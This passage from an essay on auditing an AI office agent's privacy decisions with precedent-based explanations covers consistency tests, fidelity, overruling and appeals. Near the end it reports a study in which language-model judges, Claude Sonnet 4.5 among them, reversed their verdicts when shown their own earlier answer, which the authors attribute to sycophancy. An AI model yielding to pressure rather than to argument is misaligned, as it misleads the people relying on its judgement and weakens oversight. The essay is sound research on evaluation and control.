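Researchers have had the same problem explaining classifiers, programs that sort cases into groups. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma explain a classifier's outputs without looking inside it, by treating its training data as precedents. The explanation is a three-step argument like those of HYPO and CATO. For instance, if the classifier predicts that a customer will leave a telephone company, the first side cites a past customer who left and who differs from this one in as few relevant ways as possible. The exchange shows which assumptions would let the past cases support the prediction.

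They tried the method on data about telephone customers (the Churn dataset), mushrooms and university applicants. For customers, the first side could cite a precedent with no relevant difference in 96.9% of cases where the classifier was right and 93.5% where it was wrong, so the explanations would have given a reader almost no warning of errors. The gap was larger for applicants, at 95.1% for correct predictions and 68.8% for wrong ones. The choice of precedent was also somewhat arbitrary, since the average customer had 77 equally good ones and the average applicant 106.

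The customer data were inconsistent, which is why precedents could so easily support wrong predictions. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) measured how common such inconsistency is. They count a case as consistent if no other case forces the opposite outcome for it under the result model. Applying that model requires knowing which values of each feature favour which outcome. They compared two ways of determining this: correlating each feature with the outcome separately, and fitting all the features together with logistic regression.

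| Data set | Cases | Consistent, separate correlations | Consistent, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Dutch tort law (duty to repair damage) | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| University admission | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Welfare benefit (eligible or not) | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Churn (customer left or stayed) | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
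| COMPAS (reoffended within two years) | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |

COMPAS is a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the data set contains records of real people in Florida. The other data sets are wholly or partly artificial. Two people in the COMPAS data contradict about three quarters of the 5,400 inconsistent cases. One is a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who reoffended, and the other is a 23-year-old man with eleven earlier offences who did not.

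Much of the improvement for Churn may have come from cases no longer constraining one another, although *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* treats it as a sign that regression is the better method. The number of landmarks, which are cases whose outcome no other case forces, rose from 1,259 to 6,009. Other cases supported the outcome of 82% of the customers before the change, but only 14% afterwards. The same thing happens to a greater degree with invented factors.

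The welfare data pose a different problem, because living near the hospital counts in favour of the benefit if the patient is staying there but against it if the patient only visits. No single direction is right for this feature, so the data look inconsistent even though a fixed rule produced every outcome.

Missing inputs can have a similar effect. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) examined the program's own risk scores. Judged by five features, including age and number of earlier offences, the scores were only 0% to 14% consistent. Yet the program's developers indicate that the scores come largely from regression models, which should satisfy the test if all their inputs are known. The most likely explanation is that the data lack some inputs, such as a measure of drug problems.

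A perfect consistency score was also misleading. The program's recommended levels of supervision were 84% consistent when van Woerkom and colleagues used its raw risk scores as inputs, and 100% consistent when they used the same scores on a ten-point scale. A correct conversion keeps the scores in order, so it should never remove a contradiction. The rise came from errors in the data. One man's raw score of 0.14 appeared as a 7, and another's lower score of 0.11 appeared as an 8.

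### Fixing the account before testing it

The auditor therefore has to stop adjusting the account at some point and test it on decisions that played no part in the adjustments. They can divide the decisions into a building set and a test set. On the building set they may add factors, split them and correct reasons as often as they like. Before opening the test set, they write down:

- the factors, their definitions and the side each one favours
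- the rule for identifying the reason for a decision
- the grounds for excluding a request
- the simpler method that the account has to beat.

The auditor should give this document to someone outside the audit. If the test reveals a missing factor, the auditor may add it, but the test set then becomes part of the set used to build the account, and the revised account must be tested on new decisions.

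Exclusions need as much care as factors, because dropping awkward cases can make an agent look consistent just as well as inventing factors to explain them. Prakken and Ratsma found that 20% of the cases in their admission data were inconsistent, and that removing 16 of the 500 made the rest fully consistent. With similar data, an auditor who could exclude 16 requests as "unusual" after seeing the outcomes could report that the agent was fully consistent.

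The annotators and whoever settles their disagreements should not see the outcomes. The auditor can measure the effect of hiding them by having a second team code the same requests with the outcomes visible. If the second team's coding produces fewer contradictions, knowing the outcomes probably influenced it.

### Shuffling the outcomes

The auditor can next estimate how consistent the log would be if the factors were unrelated to the decisions. They keep each request's factors, shuffle the recorded outcomes among the requests at random, and count the contradictory pairs, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real log has fewer contradictions than nearly all the shuffled ones, the factors contain some information about what the agent does.

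In an invented example, the office agent has decided each of the 49 situations with factors on both sides once, and it withholds exactly when the requester is unverified. That makes 28 refusals and 21 disclosures, with no contradictions under the result model. In 312 pairs of situations, one is at least as favourable to disclosure as the other. Such a pair becomes a contradiction if the agent discloses in the less favourable situation and withholds in the more favourable one. After a shuffle, the chance of this for any given pair is

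(21 × 28) / (49 × 48) = 0.25.

A shuffled log therefore has 312 × 0.25 = 78 contradictions on average, while the real log has none. If the agent had tossed a coin each time, the real log would also have had about 80.

The comparison is fair only if the auditor repeats every step that used the outcomes after each shuffle. Suppose the auditor invented a factor for each decision that applies only to that decision. The real log then has no contradictions, but neither do the shuffled logs if the auditor invents new factors after each shuffle. If the auditor instead keeps the factors invented for the real outcomes and shuffles only the outcomes, they will see a meaningless difference between the real and shuffled logs.

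*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* makes a similar comparison using data about real people. When the COMPAS cases were described only by age and number of earlier offences, and the outcome was whether the person reoffended, 4.2% were consistent. When the researchers replaced these outcomes with those of a short published rule for predicting reoffending, consistency rose to 100%. As they point out, one person's reoffending sets no precedent for the next person. A sensible rule for assessing risk, however, treats stronger cases at least as severely as weaker ones. Consistency can therefore distinguish between these two kinds of process when the factors stay fixed.

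Beating the shuffled logs is still a low standard. A factor that is only loosely related to the agent's decisions will usually manage it.

### Predicting decisions that the auditor held back

A harder test is fidelity, the rate at which the account predicts decisions it was not built from. In another invented example, the auditor has held back 200 of the office agent's decisions. The case base forces a decision in 80 of them, and the agent made the forced decision in 72. The results are:

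- coverage: 80 / 200 = 40%
- fidelity: 72 / 80 = 90%, with a 95% interval of about 81.5% to 94.8%.

If the log contains the same routine request thirty times, the interval around the account's score is too narrow, and most of that score may come from one easy question. All runs and rewordings of a request should go into the same set, either the one used to build the account or the one used to test it, so that the account isn't tested on requests it was built from.

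Whether 90% is good depends on what a simpler method would achieve. At a minimum, the account must do better than a baseline that always predicts the agent's more common decision. If the agent withheld in 68 of the 80 requests, this baseline would be right 85% of the time, and the account's 90% would be little evidence in its favor. If the baseline is instead right in only 60 requests, or 75%, the auditor should look at the requests where the two methods differ. If the account alone was right in 15 of these and the baseline alone in 3, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

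Better rivals are a single rule, such as "withhold if the requester is unverified", and a set of weights fitted to the same building set. In tests on other data, precedents have roughly matched simple statistical methods but not beaten them. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) compares a form of case-based argumentation with decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. On COMPAS data, the decision tree predicted reoffending with 67.5% accuracy and the case-based method with 66.3%. On artificial welfare data, both were right more than 99% of the time. If weights predict the office agent as well as precedents do, the company may still prefer precedents because people can argue about them, but it can't claim that the agent ranks reasons instead of adding up weights.

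Paulino-Passos and Toni also tried three ways of treating past cases with the same features but opposite outcomes. Averaged over different settings on the COMPAS data, accuracy was 49.1% when they kept all such cases, 57.3% when they removed them, and 64.1% when they replaced each group with one case that had the majority outcome. An auditor may therefore want to make predictions from a second version of the case base that uses majority outcomes, and leave the contradictions in the version that people inspect.

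The agent's variability also limits fidelity. If the agent discloses in 90% of runs of the same request, no account can average more than 90% accuracy in predicting individual runs of that request. Running each test request several times shows how much of the error comes from the agent's variability and how much from the account.

The test provides no evidence about how the agent made the other 120 decisions, because the case base forces neither outcome in them. A precedent forces a decision when the new request is at least as clear as an old one, so these 120 requests probably differ from the 80 and will tend to contain new combinations of factors or closer conflicts. In such cases the agent may apply the same priorities, apply different ones, or respond to the tone of the message. A company that advertised its account as "90% accurate" would mislead anyone who took this to cover all 200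 requests, because the account correctly predicted only 72 of them, or 36%.

### Changing one factor at a time

An account can pass all these tests and still be wrong about the agent's reasons. Suppose that every unverified request in the log came from an address outside the company, and the agent distrusts outside addresses but pays no attention to verification. The factor w2 (unverified requester) would then predict its decisions perfectly in both the building set and the test set, and a new test set from the same log would not reveal the mistake.

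The auditor has to break the link by writing requests in which only one of the two things changes. Paired requests have already helped to identify the reasons for individual decisions. Here they serve as a test of the whole account, so the auditor must record the predictions before running them. For the case base of c1 to c3, two predictions might be:

| Starting request | Change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
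| {d1, w1}: danger, confidence | Make the requester unverified (add w2) | Disclose becomes withhold |
| {d1, w1}: danger, confidence | Add the employee's consent (d2) | Still disclose |

The auditor should test cases where the account predicts that the agent's answer will change and cases where it predicts that the answer will stay the same, and should report the two success rates separately. An agent that changes its answer whenever somebody edits a message would pass a test made up only of the first kind, and an agent that always withholds would pass many tests made up only of the second. The auditor should also include changes that the account treats as irrelevant, such as moving a verified sender to an outside address. If the agent then refuses, w2 was a proxy for something else.

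These tests are evidence of which considerations the agent's decisions depend on. Different internal processes could still produce the same decisions under every change the auditor tries, though tests on the model's activations may rule some of them out.

### Whether readers catch errors or only feel reassured

Even an accurate account could do harm if it made its readers less careful. In *Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments*, Bei, Pomerenke and colleagues (2022) express the usual hope that if an algorithm supports its conclusions with well-presented arguments, people can detect its errors or verify that there are none, which increases trust. But an explanation may also increase trust simply because it looks orderly, even if it hasn't helped people detect errors or rule them out.

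The research on precedent-based explanation described here does not settle which effect is larger. Prakken and Ratsma ran no tests with users and say that such tests are needed. They mention one study suggesting that people see decisions as less just when the explanation cites cases than when it takes other forms. That would weigh against the fear of false reassurance, although Prakken and Ratsma add that people may simply have understood the case-based explanations better. Perceived justice is also different from the ability to find a mistake. Paulino-Passos and Toni note that there is no standard way to evaluate explanations, and they use size as a stand-in for ease of interpretation. Their case-based model had 91.2% fewer nodes on average than the decision tree for the COMPAS data. This should make it easier to read, but it does not show whether a reader would notice a wrong precedent.

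A company could run the experiment on its own staff, using a set of the agent's decisions that the privacy staff had already judged right or wrong. Reviewers would approve or reject each decision after seeing one of three versions, chosen at random: the agent's reply alone, the reply with its precedents, or the reply with precedents built from invented factors. If the third version reassured reviewers as much as the second, they would be responding to the format rather than the content.

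The company should count errors caught and correct decisions approved separately, because an overall score can hide the damage. In this invented result, one decision in ten is wrong:

| | Reply alone | Reply with precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions approved | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 40% | 20% |
| Reviewers right overall | 85% | 87.5% |

Reviewers are right more often with the precedents, but they catch only half as many of the agent's mistakes. An overseer whose job is to catch leaks would therefore be better off without the precedents.

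### An account as a public commitment

Precedent-based accounts can be defended without claiming that they describe how the agent decides. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their explanations can "fully deviate" from how the classifier works. The explanations are meant to help people justify or criticise an output, by showing what somebody would have to assume for the precedents to support it. A company could go further and adopt the account as a commitment. It would publish the priority from c1, that danger to a person outweighs keeping a confidence, and promise that its agent will follow it. People already treat a court's written reasons as commitments, whether or not those reasons describe what the judge was thinking.

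In the example with 200 decisions, the agent departed from the account eight times. Those departures are errors in the account if it is only a description of the agent, but once the account is adopted as a commitment, they are the agent's errors and the people affected have grounds for complaint.

This defence works only if somebody with authority over the agent has adopted the account, checks the agent's decisions against it and corrects the departures. The company must also say that the account is a policy and not a description of how the agent reasons. Finally, the company must not be able to excuse past decisions by inventing factors. If it can answer each complaint with a new factor that favours what the agent did, the proof about invented factors applies to its promise too, because no decision could break that promise. A new factor should therefore apply only to later requests.

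Even a sincere commitment provides little assurance about requests the account does not cover, and it does not show how the agent will behave before anyone can correct it. If the agent has disclosed an employee's address to the person threatening her, an admission that it broke company policy does little to help her. For decisions that cannot be undone, the company needs evidence that the agent follows the account, or a control that stops the agent when it does not.

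## Challenging a decision and changing the precedents

Suppose the office agent receives a message from an address it does not recognise, saying that an employee has collapsed at a trade fair and asking whether she has any allergies. She once mentioned her allergies to her whole team, so confidentiality is not an issue. The agent refuses to answer and cites c3, in which it withheld a threatened employee's address because it could not verify who was asking. A colleague who is with the collapsed employee objects on her behalf.

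The record of this refusal, c5, lists danger (d1) as a reason to grant the request, and an unverified sender (w2) and health information (w3) as reasons to refuse it. The precedent c3 ranks w2 above d1, so it forces the refusal. The colleague can argue that a factor was absent or favors the other side, that c3 does not match this request, or that c3 was wrongly decided.

The colleague first needs to know which facts made a difference. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) calls an explanation counterfactual if it gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, and semi-factual if it identifies facts that did not affect it. Here, c3 would not have forced a refusal if the agent had verified the sender, but it would still have forced one if the information had not concerned health. The agent's reply should describe c3 only by its factors,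 because the details concern another employee.

### Four ways to object

The colleague might say that the message came from the fair's medical desk and the organisers had sent the agent this address a week earlier. If the privacy staff agree that this makes the sender verified, the factors become {d1, w3}. Cases c1 to c3 leave that situation open, so the staff have to decide it. If they tell the agent to answer because of the danger, their ruling also requires disclosure in later requests where someone is in danger and the only objection is that the information concerns health. The case base then settles 16 of the 49 situations with factors on both sides, up from 12.

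The staff have also ruled on what "verified" means. The definition "an address that the organisers supplied in advance" covers few other requests, whereas "any known correspondent" would also remove w2 from c2.

The colleague could instead argue that health information counts in favour of disclosure when it would help someone treat the patient. Deleting w3 alone would not change the outcome, because c3 also requires a refusal in {d1, w2}. The staff would have to add a new factor for disclosure, such as "the information would help with treatment". The refusal would then no longer be required, because c3 does not rank w2 above danger and treatment together. Unlike a company defending its past decisions, an objector may reasonably propose a new factor, as long as it also applies to later requests that the objector would rather see refused.

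To dispute the match, the colleague can compute the relevant differences between c3 and the new request:

D(c3, c5) = ({w1, w2} \ {w2, w3}) ∪ ({d1} \ {d1}) = {w1}.

The address in c3 was confidential, unlike the allergies. The company will reply that the recorded reason for c3 was w2 alone, doubt about the sender. The auditor can test this by running {d1, w2} several times. If the agent consistently discloses, w2 was not enough for a refusal, and the reason for c3 becomes w1 and w2 together. With that reason, c3 forces a refusal in two situations instead of four, and neither is the request about allergies.

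A better argument is that c3 involved a threat, but this request involves a medical emergency, where an impostor has much less to gain. If the staff split d1 into threats and medical emergencies, then under c3, w2 outranks only threats, and they can decide c5 afresh.

The colleague's last option is to argue that c3 was a mistake. If someone with authority over the agent overrules it, the case base settles only 8 of the 49 situations and leaves c5 open. The staff might then reverse c5 and disclose the allergies because of the danger. They could not do this while c3 stood, because each case would contain the other's reason. The reversed c5 forces disclosure in 4 × 3 = 12 situations, which brings the total settled to 20.

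One of those 12 is {d1, w2}. Anyone who wrote that an employee was in danger, including the person threatening her, could then obtain her address unless she had given it in confidence. Before adopting a ruling, the staff should therefore list the situations it would newly settle. In this example, separating medical emergencies from threats gets the colleague an answer with much less risk to other employees.

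### Whose decisions should count

If the precedents come from the agent's own log, each refusal that follows c3 is added to the log as another precedent for refusing, so a mistake gains support each time it is repeated. Copying what people usually do has similar problems. Steinert and Coggins list seven problems with robots that comply with prevailing norms, including biased norms, outdated norms and tyrannies of the majority.

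Experts are another possible source. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit describe GenEth, an early system, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. Experts list the ethically relevant features of a field and decide a set of dilemmas, and a program derives general principles from their decisions. Alcaraz and colleagues instead propose estimating a weight for each reason. Their model also includes facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason without favouring either side. For example, an emergency might make verifying the sender less important, an effect that the six office factors cannot express.

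Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire norms the way common-law courts do, one decision at a time. In a later talk, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) described the resulting body of norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". The proposal addresses two difficulties that Alcaraz and colleagues describe: designers who write norms by hand have to foresee every complication, and norms that a machine learns from data are hard to read.

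The approach uses the reason model, as a summary of Canavotto's work in Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, explains. In the office it could work as follows:

1. A request arrives that the existing cases leave open.
2. Somebody with authority decides it and states the reason.
3. If the decision is consistent with the earlier cases, the priority it sets joins the case base and constrains later decisions.

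Canavotto gives the example of a robot childminder. One parent might let a child stay up on a school night because a grandmother is visiting. From then on the robot ranks the visit above the school night, although a further fact, such as a fever, could still justify an early bedtime. The other parent can add priorities on other matters. Nobody has to write out a complete ranking in advance, and every priority comes from a decision that somebody can look up. But whoever decides first constrains everyone else, so the order in which requests arrive affects the norms. An office should therefore give its staff an easy way to reopen early rulings.

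A company can also collect rulings before the agent needs them. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a process for this in *Case Repositories* and illustrate it with legal questions that people might ask an AI system. They began with 33 seed cases, many from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which details affected whether a type of reply was appropriate. One question came from a company that makes mobile games and sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know whether children played the games and whether advertisers also collected data.

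GPT-4 then wrote variations along each of these dimensions. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it separately, and in a third they shared it with the company. Members of the public would rate five types of reply to each case for appropriateness and possible harm, and correct details that made no sense. These included a refusal, a specific answer and a follow-up question. An office repository would also need follow-up questions, so that the agent could ask a sender for proof of identity.

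This process lets experts decide what matters and the public decide the outcome, which seems a sensible division. But the ratings still have to be turned into precedents, and averaging them can hide disagreement. If half the raters find a disclosure appropriate and half do not, the average may fall in the middle of the scale even though the raters are divided. Feng and colleagues note that cases on which people take no firm stance may make poor precedents. An agent most needs guidance on those same cases, so a company would have to give somebody the power to decide them and publish the reason.

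### Written principles and decided cases

Most developers guide their models with written principles rather than decided cases. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model criticises and revises its answers using such principles, and developers train it on the results. Caputo compares this method to Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges interpret the law through its underlying principles, and alignment by cases to Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy. Caputo argues that principles and cases should interact more closely. Courts make a rule more precise by applying it to varied facts. But several rules may fit the same decisions equally well, and a judge then has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy.

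The office cases have this problem because c1 and c3 fit both the rule "when someone is in danger, tell only verified people" and the rule "when someone is in danger, tell anyone who could not be the source of it". The agent should refuse the request about allergies under the first rule and may answer it under the second. The two cases cannot show which rule is better, but a written principle with a stated purpose might.

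Written principles also leave much to interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open-weight models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule requiring "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%.

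The researchers tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell all the models to read a rule in the same way, for instance narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models had no such instruction. The number of instructions that reduced disagreement, out of the 12 tested, ranged from a few to many depending on the rule.

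The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. Here a single model played 12 interpreters, each with a different instruction, and the researchers measured disagreement as

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach judgement y. D is 0 when all agree and 1 when they split evenly between two judgements. A rule that a reply "must respect everyone's privacy", among other rights, became a rule that it "must not infringe upon anyone's privacy". Average disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096. It fell for the other four rewritten rules as well, in one case from 0.413 to 0.033.

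Part of this improvement may come from making the rules less demanding. For example, a soup recipe clearly doesn't infringe anyone's privacy, but people can disagree about whether it respects everyone's privacy. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture became a ban on promoting or condoning it, which is easier to satisfy. The paper acknowledges that consistent judgements may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

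Developers have since changed how they write such documents. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of stand-alone principles with a constitution that explains why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes matters. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec illustrate many of their principles with sample replies. The experiment tested short rules without explanations or examples, so its figures are weak evidence about either document. It also did not compare rules with precedents. For an office agent, it seems reasonable to write the principle and its purpose first, then attach decided cases where readers disagree about what the principle requires.

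### Overruling and conflicting authorities

Once people can overrule precedents, the company has to decide who may overrule whom. Suppose the agent ranks below the privacy staff, and the staff rank below a privacy board. In the formal model that Di Florio and colleagues published in 2025, a decision that goes against a binding precedent without authority loses both its binding force and its power to overrule. If the staff overrule c3 but overlook a board decision that required refusals of this kind, their ruling has no effect and c3 stands. If the board's decision had already been overruled, the staff's ruling counts. A program can trace these steps if the record shows who made each ruling and when.

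In the 2024 model of Di Florio and colleagues, overruling a precedent affects only later decisions. If the agent refused a request on Monday and the board overruled c3 on Tuesday, the refusal was correct when the agent made it, although the company may still want to reverse it. In the same model, a lower court may not disregard a precedent because it expects a higher court to overrule it. An agent needs the same restriction, because otherwise it could justify any departure from precedent by predicting that the board will overrule the precedent.

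Rank can't settle a conflict between two authorities of equal standing. For example, the head of security might rule that danger justifies disclosure, while the head of privacy rules that it does not. The company has to name someone who can resolve the conflict, or tell the agent to pass such requests to a person until the two agree.

### Appeals to a language model

If a company uses a language model to hear objections, the model should respond to good arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision*, tested this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Then 20 model configurations acted as judges, each seeing the facts, the legal question and one argument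 per side from different advocates.

Each advocate argued both sides of the cases, so a judge that ignored advocacy would let each win about half the time. For a pair of advocates that won m₁ and m₂ of n contests, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

The imbalance between two advocates is the more successful one's win rate minus 0.5. Averaged over all pairs, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across judges, which means the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most uneven pairing, the more successful advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

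They also reversed the order of the two sides, and separately tried one-sided arguments. These are the results for four of the judges:

| Judge | Average win rate of the stronger advocate | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed after an opposing argument | Verdict changed when the judge also saw its own first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
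| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 69% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

A low score in the first column can mislead. GPT-5-nano seems hard to sway, but its verdict depended on the order of the arguments more than half the time, so it probably failed to tell strong arguments from weak ones. The last column matters most for an office, because an agent asked to reconsider its own refusal has its earlier answer in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way five times as often when its earlier answer was included. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user.

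Some persuasion is legitimate. When a model argued against another copy of itself, the copy that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight tests, though usually by a small margin, which suggests that legal content had some effect. The cases were chosen for their difficulty, so advocacy should matter less in routine objections. The judges were models from 2025, and the study did not measure how much the arguments would have swayed human judges. Still, a manager should not have a better chance of obtaining an employee's address because they have a better writing assistant.

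A company that uses a model for appeals should choose a different model from the one that made the decision, and should not show it the first model's answer. It should give the model arguments for both sides, present them in both orders, and send the appeal to a person if the verdicts differ. The company can also use the case record to limit the model's task to judging whether a disputed factor was present. The arguments could still sway that judgement, but a reviewer would know which finding to check.

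### What the law requires

As Prajescu and Confalonieri explain, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, allowing them only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. The person can then ask for human intervention and challenge the decision, and is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Refusing to release allergy information in an emergency could plausibly have a significant effect, but refusing to explain a colleague's absence probably would not.

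Article 86 of the EU's AI Act more explicitly gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of significant decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. An office agent that only answers requests for information may well fall outside that category. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date. Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027 for Article 86, but the Act reserved that date mainly for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a company should check the amended text before relying on either date.
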